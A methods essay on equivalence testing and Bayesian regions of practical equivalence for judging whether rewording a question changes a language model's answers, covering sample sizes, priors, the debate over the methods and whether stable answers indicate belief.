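Halving the margin quadruples the number of answers needed. Lakens gives 429 observations per group for a margin of 0.2 standard deviations and 1,713 for a margin of 0.1. At a "yes" rate of 50%, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so these margins are 10 and 5 points, and Lakens's figures match the first two entries for that rate.

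A difference test with 80% power to detect a 10-point shift would need about 390 answers per phrasing, so the equivalence test needs roughly 9% more answers. At the price Acharyya and colleagues paid, the 21,400 answers for a two-point margin would cost about 21 cents. At one cent per answer, which is plausible for a model that reasons at length, they would cost $214.

*MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of language models as maths tutors, had too small a sample to test equivalence reliably at a 5-point margin. It compared every pair of six experimental conditions, with 530 dialogues per condition. All 15 pairs passed the equivalence test at a margin of 10 points, but only three passed at 5 points. The published intervals imply a standard error of about 2.5 points, so even two identical conditions would have had about a 27% chance of passing at 5 points. The study would have needed about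 1,150 dialogues per condition for 80% power. The 12 failures are therefore weak evidence that the conditions differ by 5 points or more.

Narrow margins are very expensive to test when some of the answers come from people. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes using TOST to check whether a model reproduces the effects found in human studies, and suggests a typical margin of 0.05 standard deviations. Even with unlimited model answers and perfect agreement between the model and people, checking a difference between two conditions would require about 6,850 people per condition, which few studies that use a language model to save money could afford.

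### When the planning assumptions are wrong

The formula requires a guess at the "yes" rate. Cen, Arani and Tang (2025), in *The Role of Outcome Response Rate in Planning Biosimilar Studies*, simulated drug trials with a margin of 5 points. They planned for 80% power, assuming 20% of patients would respond to treatment. If the true response rate was 15%, power rose to 90.2%, and if it was 25%, power fell to 69.9%. With an assumed rate of 50%, an error of 5 points barely changed the power. A researcher who doesn't know the "yes" rate can therefore assume 50%, which gives the largest sample size.

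Rare answers require the most observations when the margin is set in odds, although they require the fewest when it is set in percentage points. For a margin that allows the odds to change by less than a factor of two, the same reasoning gives about 140 answers per phrasing at a "yes" rate of 50%, 3,600 at 1% and 36,000 at 0.1%. A researcher who studies dangerous advice using a margin in odds should therefore plan for the lowest rate that seems plausible.

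Data that pass the test on one scale can also fail it on another. Cen and colleagues converted a 5-point margin on the difference between two response rates into the corresponding limits on the ratio of those rates. The two tests still disagreed in 3.4% to 24.9% of simulated trials, most often when the response rate was low.

Assuming zero true shift is riskier, because a small real shift is more likely than none. The observed shift then tends to be closer to one edge of the margin, which leaves less room for sampling noise. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* (Shieh, 2016) gives an approximation that replaces δ² in the formula with (δ − |s|)², where s is the true shift. It also replaces 1.282 with 0.842, because usually only the nearer edge still affects power. For a margin of 10 points and "yes" rates on either side of 50%, 80% power requires the following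 numbers, with the 2-point case calculated exactly.

| True shift | Answers per phrasing |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 430 |
| 2 points | 505 |
| 5 points | 1,230 |
| 8 points | 7,700 |
| 9 points | 30,700 |

If the true shift is 10 points, the phrasings are not equivalent, so the test should rarely pass, and no sample size gives it a good chance of passing. With 430 answers per phrasing and a true shift of 5 points, the test passes only 43% of the time. It is therefore safer to base the sample size on the largest shift that a harmless rewording could plausibly cause.

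The plan should fix the number of answers, or use a stricter threshold that allows for repeated testing. If the true shift is exactly at the margin, doubling the sample after a failed test and testing again raises the chance of falsely claiming equivalence from 5% to about 8%. More attempts raise it further.

### Many questions

For an average over many questions, the shifts on individual questions provide the variance. If their standard deviation is σ, the number of questions for 80% power at zero average shift is

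N = 8.56 × σ² / δ²

Here σ² includes sampling noise, which shrinks as the researcher collects more answers per question. Suppose the true shifts have a standard deviation of 15 points, the "yes" rates are near 80% or 20%, and the margin is 5 points.

| Answers per question and phrasing | Questions needed | Total answers per phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,174 | 1,174 |
| 5 | 297 | 1,485 |
| 20 | 132 | 2,640 |
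| 100 | 89 | 8,900 |
| Unlimited | 78 | |

A study needs the fewest total answers when it asks many questions once each, but good questions are usually harder to get than answers. Collecting more answers per question can make up for having too few questions only to a point. In this example, a study with fewer than 78 questions would have less than 80% power even if the researcher knew every shift exactly.

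When a study records one right or wrong outcome per question and phrasing, churn replaces σ² in the formula. The change for each question is −1, 0 or +1, so its square is 1 if the outcome changed and 0 otherwise. If the average change is zero, the variance of the changes equals the average of these squares, which is the share of questions whose outcome changed.

Pairing reduces the number of questions needed because a question usually gets the same outcome under both wordings. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, a paper about medical tests, gives the possible range of disagreement between two tests with the same accuracy p as zero to 2p(1 − p). At the upper end, a paired study needs as many questions as an unpaired one. With an accuracy of 80%, the upper end is 32%. If churn, the share of questions whose outcome changes, is 8%, a paired study needs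 a quarter as many questions as an unpaired one.

A pilot can supply the churn figure, which will be high if the model's answers are evenly split. The researcher can count how many outcomes changed without looking at the direction, and this count gives little information about the average shift.

### The certification tables

Singh used this approach to calculate how many test items a developer needs to show that a compressed model is as accurate as its original. Singh's tables use the churn observed in the 1,707 public comparisons. At the median churn of 12.0%, the pooled requirement is 7,420 items for a margin of 1 point, 1,855 for 2 points and 825 for 3 points.

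These requirements are too low because the formula adds 0.842 to 1.645 where it should add 1.282. Using 0.842 would give 80% power if the estimate could fail the test on only one side. But Singh assumes a true difference of zero, so the estimate can be either too high or too low to pass, each with 20% probability. The test therefore has 60% power, not the stated 80%.

With 1,855 pooled items and 12% churn, the standard error is 0.80 points. The 90% interval fits inside ±2 points only if the observed difference is within 0.68 points (0.842 standard errors) of zero. If the true difference is zero, that happens 60% of the time.

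In the appendix on the method, Singh justifies the correct use of 1.645 instead of 1.96, but not the use of 0.842. Lakens and Shieh both use a value larger than 0.842 when the true difference is zero. This correction raises every entry by about 39%, and the table shows it for some of the benchmarks at a margin of 2 points.

| Benchmark | Median churn | Items according to Singh | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
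| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 3.4% | 519 | 720 |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 4.8% | 749 | 1,040 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 14.0% | 2,164 | 3,000 |
| All comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | 2,570 |

With the corrected value, certifying equivalence takes slightly more items than detecting a difference as large as the margin, as Lakens also says of equivalence tests in general. Singh writes that detecting the difference takes more.

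The paper's main arguments still hold. Pairing reduces the number of items required by a factor of 2.3 to 14.7, depending on the benchmark, because the paired and unpaired figures contain the same error. The number required also depends on churn, not on difficulty. GPQA is harder than MMLU for these models (median accuracy of 37% against 49%), but it needs about a third as many items.

Singh also audited 16 published claims that compression leaves a model's quality practically unchanged. None of the sources stated a margin in advance, and five reported too little to assess numerically. Of the other 11, only the paper on the compression method GPTQ had fewer items than the 2-point margin requires, with 1,838 against Singh's figure of 2,010. The corrected figure is about 2,780, so the shortfall is larger than Singh reports. The other ten still have enough items at the median churn, since each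 could detect a difference of half the margin or less.

Many public comparisons are much smaller. Among 1,398 comparisons involving models that volunteers had compressed, mostly in 2023, only 4.9% passed TOST with a 2-point margin, 26.5% showed a significant difference, and 69% were inconclusive on both tests. Among 309 newer comparisons from a single vendor, 78% were inconclusive on both, even though compression changed those models less.

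Singh warns against applying the tables to benchmarks or compression methods outside the collection, and rewording differs even more from what the collection covers. A study of paraphrases therefore has to measure its own churn. It can then use the corrected formula to find a minimum sample size, since any true average shift increases the number needed.

### When 198 questions are too few

The ICML audit, *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck*, ran into this limit in its three inconclusive comparisons. It measured confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's stated probability and the outcome, and set a margin of 0.015. With 198 questions, the test has 80% power only if the paired score differences have a standard deviation of at most about 0.07. If a model gives a wrong answer and its confidence changes from 70% to 65%, the squared gap for that question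 changes by about 0.07. Modest changes in confidence can therefore make the test inconclusive.

The 198 questions are all of GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA benchmark, so the team could not add more from the same set. Sampling more answers would not help much if the differences between questions are real. A researcher in this position can add another benchmark, justify a wider margin, or report that the data are inconclusive. For one of the three comparisons, a change in temperature, the interval excluded zero, so the team could tell which direction the score moved but not whether the change was negligible.

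The same audit did establish equivalence when it tested whether having probabilities for only the few most likely tokens affects calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The measured effect was at most 0.00006, against a margin of 0.02. When a change leaves nearly every individual result the same, the differences have very little variance, so even a small set of questions can be enough to show equivalence.

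### Several paraphrases of one question

All K tested paraphrases can be called equivalent to a reference phrasing only if each one passes its equivalence test. This requires no correction for multiple tests, but it lowers the overall power. If five independent tests each have 80% power, all five pass with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

The tests are usually not independent, because they all use the same answers to the reference phrasing. A reference rate that is too high by chance therefore affects all five comparisons. If every phrasing has the same number of answers, this dependence raises the chance that all five tests pass to about 43%, which is still low.

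To have an 80% chance that all the paraphrases pass, a study needs more answers per phrasing, but that number grows much more slowly than the number of paraphrases. With a margin of 10 points and a "yes" rate near 50%, a single paraphrase needs about 430 answers per phrasing. If the tests are treated as independent, five paraphrases need about 670, ten need 770 and twenty need 880.

Extra answers to the reference phrasing are especially useful because they improve every comparison. Shieh gives a square-root rule for two groups with different costs per observation. If an observation in one group costs four times as much, that group should have half as many observations. Here, adding one answer to every paraphrase requires five answers, so the reference phrasing should get about √5 ≈ 2.2 times as many answers as each paraphrase. For 80% power on each separate test, this takes 2,240 answers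 in total, compared with 2,570 if every phrasing gets the same number.

These numbers apply when none of the paraphrases shifts the answers at all. In practice, the number of answers needed depends mostly on the paraphrase with the largest true shift. If four paraphrases have no effect and the fifth shifts the rate by 8 points, the fifth needs about 7,700 answers for 80% power at a margin of 10 points.

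Even if all five paraphrases pass against the reference, that doesn't show they are equivalent to one another. If B's "yes" rate is 9 points above the reference and C's is 9 points below, both are within 10 points of it, but they differ from each other by 18. In general, two paraphrases within δ of the same reference can differ by almost 2δ. To show that any two phrasings are interchangeable, a researcher can either test every pair, which means 15 tests for six phrasings, or halve the margin around the reference, which takes four times as many answers.

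### Rewording in general

Passing all the tests supports a claim only about the paraphrases in the study. The claim that rewording the question does not matter also covers untested paraphrases, and collecting more answers to the same five paraphrases cannot establish it. To support that broader claim, the researcher needs to define a population of paraphrases and sample randomly from it.

Suppose a share π of the population shifts the answers by at least the margin. The chance that K randomly chosen paraphrases all fall within the margin is (1 − π)ᴷ. Setting this to 5% and solving for π gives the largest share that the data cannot rule out at the 5% level:

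π = 1 − 0.05^(1/K)

| Paraphrases tested, all within the margin | Share of the population that may still be outside it |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If ten out of ten paraphrases fall within the margin, the result is still compatible with a population in which one paraphrase in four causes a shift that matters. To lower the upper bound on that proportion to 5%, the researcher needs 59 paraphrases, all within the margin. If one falls outside, the researcher needs 93 in total for the same bound.

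The calculation assumes random sampling, which studies of rewording rarely achieve. A researcher who writes ten paraphrases by hand tends to choose natural ones. A model that writes ten in one reply often produces variations on the same few patterns, which carry less information than ten independent draws. A researcher could define the population as all rewrites that a given model produces from a given instruction, each in a fresh conversation, and that two human readers accept as having the same meaning. The bound then applies only to those rewrites, not to whatever users might type. If the population is small, like the 72 harmless rewordings of the question about Ronald Fisher, it is simpler to test all of them.

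Testing more questions does not make up for testing too few paraphrases. A researcher who rewords an instruction once and uses the new version with 1,000 questions has still tested only one paraphrase of the instruction.

The table also assumes that the researcher knows each shift exactly, which is nearly true if they can read the probabilities directly. If they estimate the shifts from samples and use TOST, a paraphrase outside the margin can still pass up to 5% of the time. A 5% bound then requires 62 passes instead of 59.

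The bigger difficulty is passing all 62 tests, which is practically impossible if each has 80% power. If rewording causes no true shifts, the margin is 10 points and the "yes" rate is near 50%, an 80% chance of passing them all takes roughly 1,040 answers per phrasing, or about 65,000 in total. At Acharyya and colleagues' price, those answers would cost well under a dollar. Finding 62 paraphrases that keep the meaning is likely to cost far more, because people have to check them.

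Assuming that differences follow a normal distribution can reduce the number of paraphrases needed. *Assessing individual equivalence in parallel group and crossover designs*, a paper on medical studies, uses this assumption to test whether a chosen central share of individual differences lies within set bounds. In its simulations, the test wrongly claimed equivalence about 5% of the time, as intended. A TOST version did so less than 0.6% of the time, so it is needlessly strict for this purpose.

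Similar reasoning applies to paraphrases, using a tolerance interval. Suppose ten randomly chosen paraphrases have an average shift of +1 point with a standard deviation of 2. If shifts in the population follow a normal distribution, the average plus or minus 3.38 standard deviations covers at least 95% of them, with 95% confidence. That range is −5.8 to +7.8 points, which is inside a margin of 10, so ten paraphrases would be enough to support a claim that otherwise needs 59.

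It is risky to assume that the shifts caused by rewording follow a normal distribution. Most paraphrases may shift the answers by a point or two, while an occasional double negative shifts them by 40. A normal curve fitted to ten mild paraphrases would give a 40-point shift a probability of almost zero. Counting paraphrases needs a larger sample, but its bound holds however the shifts are distributed.

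## The Bayesian region of practical equivalence

TOST limits how often researchers wrongly claim equivalence, but it doesn't give the probability that the shift is smaller than the margin. If the margin is 10 percentage points, a TOST p-value of 0.07 doesn't mean that there is a 7% chance of a shift of 10 points or more. Bayesian statistics can provide this probability if the researcher states how plausible each shift was before the experiment. Bayesians call the range of negligible shifts the region of practical equivalence, or ROPE, which in this example runs from −10 to +10 points.

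### Prior, posterior and HDI

A prior is a probability distribution that describes which values the researcher considers plausible before seeing the data. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior probability of each value by the probability of the observed data if that value were true, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The resulting distribution is the posterior.

In the running example, the unknown quantities are the true "yes" rates for phrasings A and B. The simplest prior for each is uniform, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After y "yes" answers out of n, the posterior for a rate is then a beta distribution with parameters y + 1 and n − y + 1. Phrasing A got 164 "yes" answers out of 200 and B got 156 out of 200, so the posteriors are Beta(165, 37) for A and Beta(157, 45) for B.

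To get the posterior for the shift, a computer can draw 100,000 random rates from each distribution and subtract them in pairs. The differences average +4.0 points, with a standard deviation of 4.0. About 93.5% of them lie between −10 and +10, and this share is the posterior probability that the shift is inside the ROPE.

The 95% highest-density interval, or HDI, is the narrowest range that contains 95% of the posterior probability. Here it runs from −3.9 to +11.8 points, almost the same as the 95% confidence interval, because a uniform prior adds only about as much information as one extra "yes" and one extra "no" per phrasing. Unlike the confidence interval, the HDI contains the true shift with 95% probability, given the prior.

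### Kruschke's rule

The psychologist John Kruschke proposed a way to turn the HDI into a decision, which Kruschke (2018) sets out in *Rejecting or Accepting Parameter Values*:

- If the whole 95% HDI lies inside the ROPE, accept practical equivalence.
- If the whole HDI lies outside the ROPE, reject it.
- Otherwise, withhold judgement.

With 200 answers per phrasing, the HDI extends past +10 points, so the researcher withholds judgement. With 1,000 answers per phrasing and the same observed rates, the HDI runs from +0.5 to +7.5 points, so the researcher can accept equivalence.

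Kruschke's rule is stricter than TOST at the usual 5% level, because TOST requires only the 90% confidence interval to fit inside the margin. With observed rates of 82% and 78%, TOST needs about 240 answers per phrasing to show equivalence, while Kruschke's rule needs about 340. A researcher who wants the two to agree can use a 90% HDI.

### Reporting the probability itself

The verdict "undecided" does not distinguish an HDI that barely crosses the edge of the ROPE from one that is spread evenly across it. Liao, Midya and Berg (2019), in *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE)*, therefore recommend reporting the posterior probability inside the ROPE and accepting equivalence if it exceeds 95%. This is never stricter than the HDI rule, because a ROPE that contains the whole 95% HDI must contain at least 95% of the posterior probability.

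The rule of Liao and colleagues can be more lenient than Kruschke's. With 300 answers per phrasing and the same rates, the HDI extends past the ROPE to +10.4 points, so Kruschke's rule gives no decision. But the probability inside the ROPE is 96.8%, so the researcher can accept equivalence under the rule of Liao and colleagues. TOST also passes, with a p-value of 0.033. With priors this vague, the probability outside the ROPE is usually close to the TOST p-value, so TOST and the rule of Liao and colleagues tend to agree.

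The two Bayesian rules are easy to confuse, but they can give different results on the same data. *Not All Claims are Created Equal* (Sadeqi Azer, Khashabi and colleagues, 2019) compared two question-answering systems that scored 72.4% and 68.9% on 2,376 questions. With uniform priors, the 95% HDI for the gap ran from 0.94 to 6.12 points, slightly overlapping the ROPE of ±1 point. The paper concluded that the data could not support, with 95% probability, the claim that the first system was better by at least a point. But the posterior probability of a lead that large is about 97%, so the data do support the claim. Only Kruschke's rule is inconclusive, because the HDI leaves out some probability at both ends, including leads above 6.12 points, which also satisfy the claim.

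### The Bayes factor

A Bayes factor measures how much the data change the odds of a hypothesis. For practical equivalence, it is

(posterior odds that the shift is inside the ROPE) / (prior odds that it is inside)

Liao and colleagues prove that this gives the standard Bayes factor for a hypothesis about a range of values. Researchers can therefore compute this Bayes factor from the same random draws they use for the HDI.

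Two rates drawn independently from uniform distributions differ by at least 10 points with probability 0.9² = 81%. The uniform priors therefore put 19% of the probability inside the ROPE, so the prior odds of equivalence are 0.19/0.81 ≈ 0.23. After 200 answers per phrasing, the posterior odds are 0.935/0.065 ≈ 14.4. The Bayes factor is the ratio of posterior to prior odds, about 61 in favour of equivalence. *How to choose between different Bayesian posterior indices for hypothesis testing* (Kelter, 2020) compares four proposed scales of verbal labels for Bayes factors, and a factor of 61 is "strong" or "very strong" evidence on all four.

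TOST and Kruschke's rule are both inconclusive on these data. The Bayes factor favours equivalence much more strongly because it compares small shifts with everything the prior allowed outside the ROPE, and most of that was implausible for two paraphrases. The uniform priors put 64% of the probability on shifts of more than 20 points. They also treat the two phrasings as unrelated, so even if A's "yes" rate is known to be 82%, B's is as likely to be 5% as 80%.

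The data almost rule out these huge shifts, which raises the Bayes factor in favor of equivalence. If the alternative includes only shifts of 10 to 20 points, the Bayes factor falls from 61 to about 13. The evidence against a shift at the edge of the equivalence region is weaker still, because the observed answers are only about three times as probable with a true shift of +4 points as with one of +10.

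This effect can produce a high Bayes factor from very little data. Suppose a model answers "yes" 16 times out of 20 to each phrasing. The HDI runs from −24 to +24 points, the probability that the shift is inside the ROPE is just under 60%, and a sample this small could not pass TOST. The Bayes factor is still about 6 in favour of equivalence, which counts as "moderate" evidence on two of the scales in Kelter's comparison.

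The comparison of question-answering systems shows the same problem in reverse, because a Bayes factor above 1 can support a hypothesis that remains very improbable. The uniform priors put only 2% of the probability inside the ROPE of ±1 point, and the data raised this to only about 3%. Because the probability rose, the Bayes factor slightly favours equivalence. Sadeqi Azer and colleagues correctly calculate a factor in that direction, 1.38, although their introduction reports 1.32 in favour of a difference of at least a point.

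### A prior that expects small effects

For paraphrases, a prior under which the two rates are probably close is more realistic. One such prior gives the shift a normal distribution centred on zero and leaves the average of the two rates open. The table shows the results of using this prior with two different standard deviations on the same 200 answers per phrasing.

| Prior | Probability inside the ROPE before the data | After the data | 95% HDI, in points | Bayes factor for equivalence |
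|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on both rates | 19% | 93.5% | −4 to +12 | 61 |
| Normal shift, standard deviation 10 points | 68% | 96% | −4 to +11 | 11 |
| Normal shift, standard deviation 5 points | 95% | 99% | −4 to +9 | 6 |

A narrower prior raises the posterior probability of equivalence. It also lowers the Bayes factor, because someone who already expected a small shift learns less from data that suggest one. With a prior standard deviation of 5 points, Kruschke's rule accepts equivalence, but the Bayes factor is only a tenth of its earlier value.

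The acceptance in the last row is suspect because the 95% HDI of that prior, from −9.8 to +9.8 points, is already inside the ROPE. Under Kruschke's rule, the researcher could have accepted equivalence before collecting any data. A report that relies on an informative prior should therefore give the probability inside the ROPE both before and after the data, so that readers can see how much of it came from the experiment.

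The prior also needs a justification. The best one is probably data on how much similar rewordings shifted the same model's answers to other questions. Without such data, the researcher can repeat the analysis with several priors, as in the table.

More answers make the choice of prior less important for the HDI but not for the Bayes factor. With 1,000 answers per phrasing, the HDIs from the first and last priors differ by less than one point at either end, but the Bayes factors are about 11,000 and 700, proportionally further apart than before. Kelter (2019), in *Blending the New Statistics with Mixture Modeling*, lists this persistent sensitivity to the prior among the main objections to Bayes factors. Both factors here are so large that the choice of prior hardly matters, but it would matter for a result closer to the edge of the region.

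Liao and colleagues explain why posterior probabilities are more stable than Bayes factors when the prior is widened. A wider prior makes the alternative fit the data worse, which raises the Bayes factor in favour of equivalence. But it also lowers the prior probability of equivalence, and the two changes largely cancel out in the posterior. Liao and colleagues add that even many statisticians find it hard to follow how a single prior on the shift links the Bayes factor to the prior probability of equivalence.

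### The dispute over which method is better

Linde, Tendeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Decisions about equivalence*, compared TOST, the HDI rule and the Bayes factor in simulations. With the usual decision thresholds, the Bayes factor detected equivalence more often than the other two. Göppert, Meyen and Franz, in *Allowing for Indecisive Outcomes*, describe this advantage as especially large for small samples. Linde and colleagues recommended that researchers rely more on the Bayes factor, although it also led to more false claims of equivalence.

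In *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, a reply to a preprint of the comparison, Campbell and Gustafson (2021) repeated the simulations with the thresholds adjusted so that all three methods falsely claimed equivalence at the same rate. The methods then missed true equivalence at almost exactly the same rate. Campbell and Gustafson conclude that researchers can approximately reproduce each method from the others, so simulated performance is a poor reason to prefer one.

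In the running example with uniform priors, a Bayes factor of 3 corresponds to a posterior probability of only 41% that the shift is inside the ROPE. On Kelter's scales, 3 is where evidence starts to count as more than negligible. Suppose a researcher collects 200 answers per phrasing and claims equivalence whenever the factor exceeds 3. If the true rates are 80% and 70%, a shift of exactly 10 points, the researcher will wrongly claim equivalence roughly 60% of the time, compared with about 5% for TOST.

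The extra power came from a lower standard of proof. Raising the threshold to 81 removes the difference, because a Bayes factor of 81 corresponds to a posterior probability of 95%. The observed factor of 61 is then below the threshold, and the data are inconclusive by every method.

In *Practical Implications of Equating Equivalence Tests*, Linde and colleagues replied that this result has little bearing on how researchers use the methods. This is a fair point, because most researchers use the conventional thresholds and few would require a Bayes factor of 81. But it is also a reason to be cautious about their recommendation, since the conventional threshold is what makes a Bayes factor more lenient in practice. For studies of rewording, Campbell and Gustafson have the better argument. No method gets much more information from the same answers than the others, so a researcher should choose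 one based on the statement they want to make.

TOST suits someone who needs to limit false claims of equivalence over many studies, such as a developer who certifies a new prompt every week. A posterior probability suits someone who has to decide about one prompt and can defend a prior. A Bayes factor helps measure how much an experiment should change people's minds, if the alternative hypothesis includes only shifts that someone seriously expects.

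### HDIs depend on the scale

The HDI is the narrowest interval on a particular scale, but that interval may not be the narrowest on another. The verdict can therefore depend on which scale the researcher uses to express the same quantity, a weakness that matters for odds.

In this version of the running example, the ROPE contains every change that multiplies or divides the odds of "yes" by less than two. The researcher can compute the HDI for the odds ratio (A's odds divided by B's), or compute it for the ratio's logarithm and convert the endpoints back to odds ratios. The researcher can also divide B's odds by A's instead. All the rows below use the same answers, uniform priors and ROPE.

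| Quantity used for the HDI | 95% HDI, as a ratio of odds | Inside 0.5 to 2? |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the odds ratio, A to B | 0.79 to 2.09 | no |
| Odds ratio, A to B | 0.73 to 1.995 | yes |
| Odds ratio, B to A | 0.44 to 1.21 | no |

A researcher could thus turn "undecided" into "equivalent" by swapping the labels of the phrasings. The posterior probability that the odds change by less than a factor of two is 96.2% in every row, which is a strong argument for reporting the probability inside the ROPE. Someone who prefers an interval can use the one that leaves out 2.5% of the posterior at each end, because its limits convert correctly from one scale to another.

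### A ROPE on the spread across paraphrases

The claim that wording does not matter in general also covers untested paraphrases. A hierarchical model directly describes how much the answers vary across paraphrases. It assumes that each paraphrase has its own true shift from the reference phrasing, and that these shifts are draws from a population with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ. The researcher estimates μ, σ and the individual shifts together.

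In *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016) developed a model of this kind to compare the accuracy of two classifiers on many datasets. The same structure suits rewording if paraphrases replace the datasets.

A robustness claim can then use a ROPE for σ, for example from 0 to 5 points. If μ is near zero and the shifts are roughly normal, a σ below 5 points means that about 95% of paraphrases shift the answers by less than 10 points. Shifts in opposite directions cannot cancel out, because both increase σ.

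Suppose ten randomly chosen paraphrases shift the "yes" rate by an average of +1 point, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the researcher knows each shift almost exactly. The observed standard deviation is inside the ROPE, but ten paraphrases are too few to estimate the population standard deviation, σ, precisely. Under a standard vague prior, uniform in the logarithm of σ, the probability that σ is below 5 points is only 76%. Under another vague prior, uniform in σ itself, it is 67%. With the first prior, the researcher would need 36 paraphrases with the same observed standard deviation to reach 95%.

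A researcher can also set a ROPE for the shift that the next paraphrase will cause. For the same ten paraphrases and the first prior, there is a 95.6% probability that a new one will shift the answers by less than 10 points. This is a weaker claim than having 95% confidence that at least 95% of paraphrases stay within the ROPE, because the probability averages over all the populations that the data allow, including some where many paraphrases fall outside it. The tolerance interval for these ten shifts runs from −12.5 to +14.5 points, which extends beyond the ROPE, so the data don't support the stronger claim.

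When researchers estimate the shifts from sampled answers, the hierarchical model also separates their true spread from sampling noise. With 200 answers per phrasing and a "yes" rate near 80%, noise alone gives the observed shifts a standard deviation of about 3 points. The model allows for this by pulling each estimated shift towards the average, about halfway if the true spread is also 3 points. In simulations by Corani and colleagues, this adjustment cut the mean squared error of the estimates by more than half.

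Corani and colleagues' model uses a Student distribution instead of a normal one, so it gives more probability to extreme values, such as the effect of a double negative. But if all ten tested paraphrases are mild, the estimated chance of an extreme value depends mostly on the prior. They found that their results were sometimes sensitive to the prior on the parameter that controls how common extreme values are.

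For each plausible population, their decision rule determines whether the most likely outcome on a new dataset is that the first program is better, the second is better, or the two are equivalent. It then reports how often each outcome is the most likely. The reported probability of equivalence is therefore different from the probability that the next difference falls inside the ROPE. If the data showed beyond doubt that the difference would fall inside the ROPE on 60% of new datasets, the reported probability of equivalence would be 100%.

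This happened to a lesser degree in one of the simulations by Corani and colleagues, which compared two programs with about 80% of the true differences inside the ROPE and 20% outside. With 50 datasets, the rule still declared the programs equivalent with more than 95% probability in about 70% of the simulation runs. A researcher claiming that rewording is harmless should instead report the estimated share of paraphrases inside the ROPE, with its uncertainty.

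### When the verdict follows the width

The limits of a ROPE are a matter of judgement, like the margin δ, and need the same kind of justification. Corani and colleagues use ±1 percentage point as a default for accuracy, but say no limits are uniquely correct and suggest showing results for several widths.

Liao and colleagues analysed 22 trials of beta-blockers after a heart attack and found that the conclusion changed with the width of the ROPE. They measured the effect on mortality as a change in the log odds. With a ROPE of ±0.1, the Bayes factor was 35.6 in favour of a meaningful effect. With ±0.2 it fell to 4.4, and with ±0.3 it favoured equivalence by a factor of about 2.4. Part of the change came from the prior, which they widened along with the ROPE.

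*Fusion or Confusion?* (Rheude, Eils and Wild, 2025) shows the same movement with fixed priors. The study tested 19 machine-learning methods for combining several kinds of input, such as X-rays and laboratory results, on nine datasets. It compared each with a simple baseline, using the model and decision rule of Corani and colleagues. The table gives the results for Coupled Mamba, one of the strongest methods.

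| ROPE | Coupled Mamba better | Equivalent | Baseline better |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 points | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| ±1 point | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| ±2 points | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.01 |

Coupled Mamba was ahead by an estimated 0.6 points on average, with a 95% interval from 0.6 points behind to 2.1 points ahead. These figures are the same in every row. The most likely conclusion is that Coupled Mamba is better under the narrowest ROPE and that the two are equivalent under the widest.

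Rheude and colleagues call their conclusions robust to reasonable choices of the ROPE. That is fair for their main claim, that no complex method shows strong evidence of a meaningful advantage, because even 0.64 is far from certainty. But they also say the data support practical equivalence between Coupled Mamba and the baseline at ±1 point, and robustness is harder to claim there. The 0.67 is weak support, especially since it only measures how often equivalence was the most likely of three outcomes.

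The width matters much less when a difference is far from the limits. A method called DGL trailed the baseline by an estimated 7.8 points, and the probability that the baseline was better was 0.98 at all three widths. Studies of rewording more often produce shifts of a few points, close to the limits that researchers tend to choose, so a plot of the probability inside the ROPE against the ROPE's width is more informative there than a conclusion at a single width.

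## What margin makes a claim about belief meaningful

Some researchers reword questions to find out what a model believes. An equivalence test can support only the claim that the model's answers stay practically the same across wordings. Concluding that the model believes those answers takes a further argument, and the weak points of that argument affect which margin makes sense.

### The argument and its critics

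The argument has three steps:

1. A belief concerns a proposition, meaning what a sentence states, and not the sentence itself.
2. So whatever expresses a belief should vary little across sentences that state the same proposition.
3. So a large shift between such sentences counts against reading the answer as a belief.

According to *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), the most common philosophical account treats belief as an attitude towards the truth of a proposition. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have such an attitude. Dispositionalists look at behaviour, so they count a model's answers as part of what having the belief consists in. Representationalists look for an internal state that stands for the proposition, so they treat the answers only as evidence of belief, and stable answers can have other causes. No theory is generally accepted, and some people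 object to ascribing beliefs to AI systems at all.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, defend a version of the second step. They propose four criteria for calling something inside a model belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use, which means that the model's output depends on it. Coherence requires, among other things, that the belief researchers extract stay the same when a sentence is rephrased without changing its meaning. If "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" gave different readings, the method would be detecting features of the sentence instead of a belief about the cup. But their criteria apply to internal representations, and they doubt that anyone can find stable beliefs from a model's behaviour alone, so applying the coherence requirement to answers goes further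 than they do.

Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, measured how often a model gave the same output to two paraphrases. Their models had about 100 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The outputs agreed for 69.5% of pairs on questions such as which team a player belongs to, and for 25.8% on a task of completing facts about people. They concluded that the models had belief-like qualities to a limited extent, and that being belief-like is a matter of degree. The thesis *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) makes the related but weaker claim that handling paraphrases competently indicates some representation of meaning.

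The second step holds only if the believer can tell that the two sentences are equivalent. Someone who doesn't know that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens can believe that Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* and deny that Clemens did. The fact-completion task of Hase and colleagues has this problem, because its paraphrases replace people's names with aliases, such as "Mary Lowe Good" for "Mary Good". Some of the disagreement may occur because the model did not know the alias. A test of belief should avoid rewordings that require extra knowledge.

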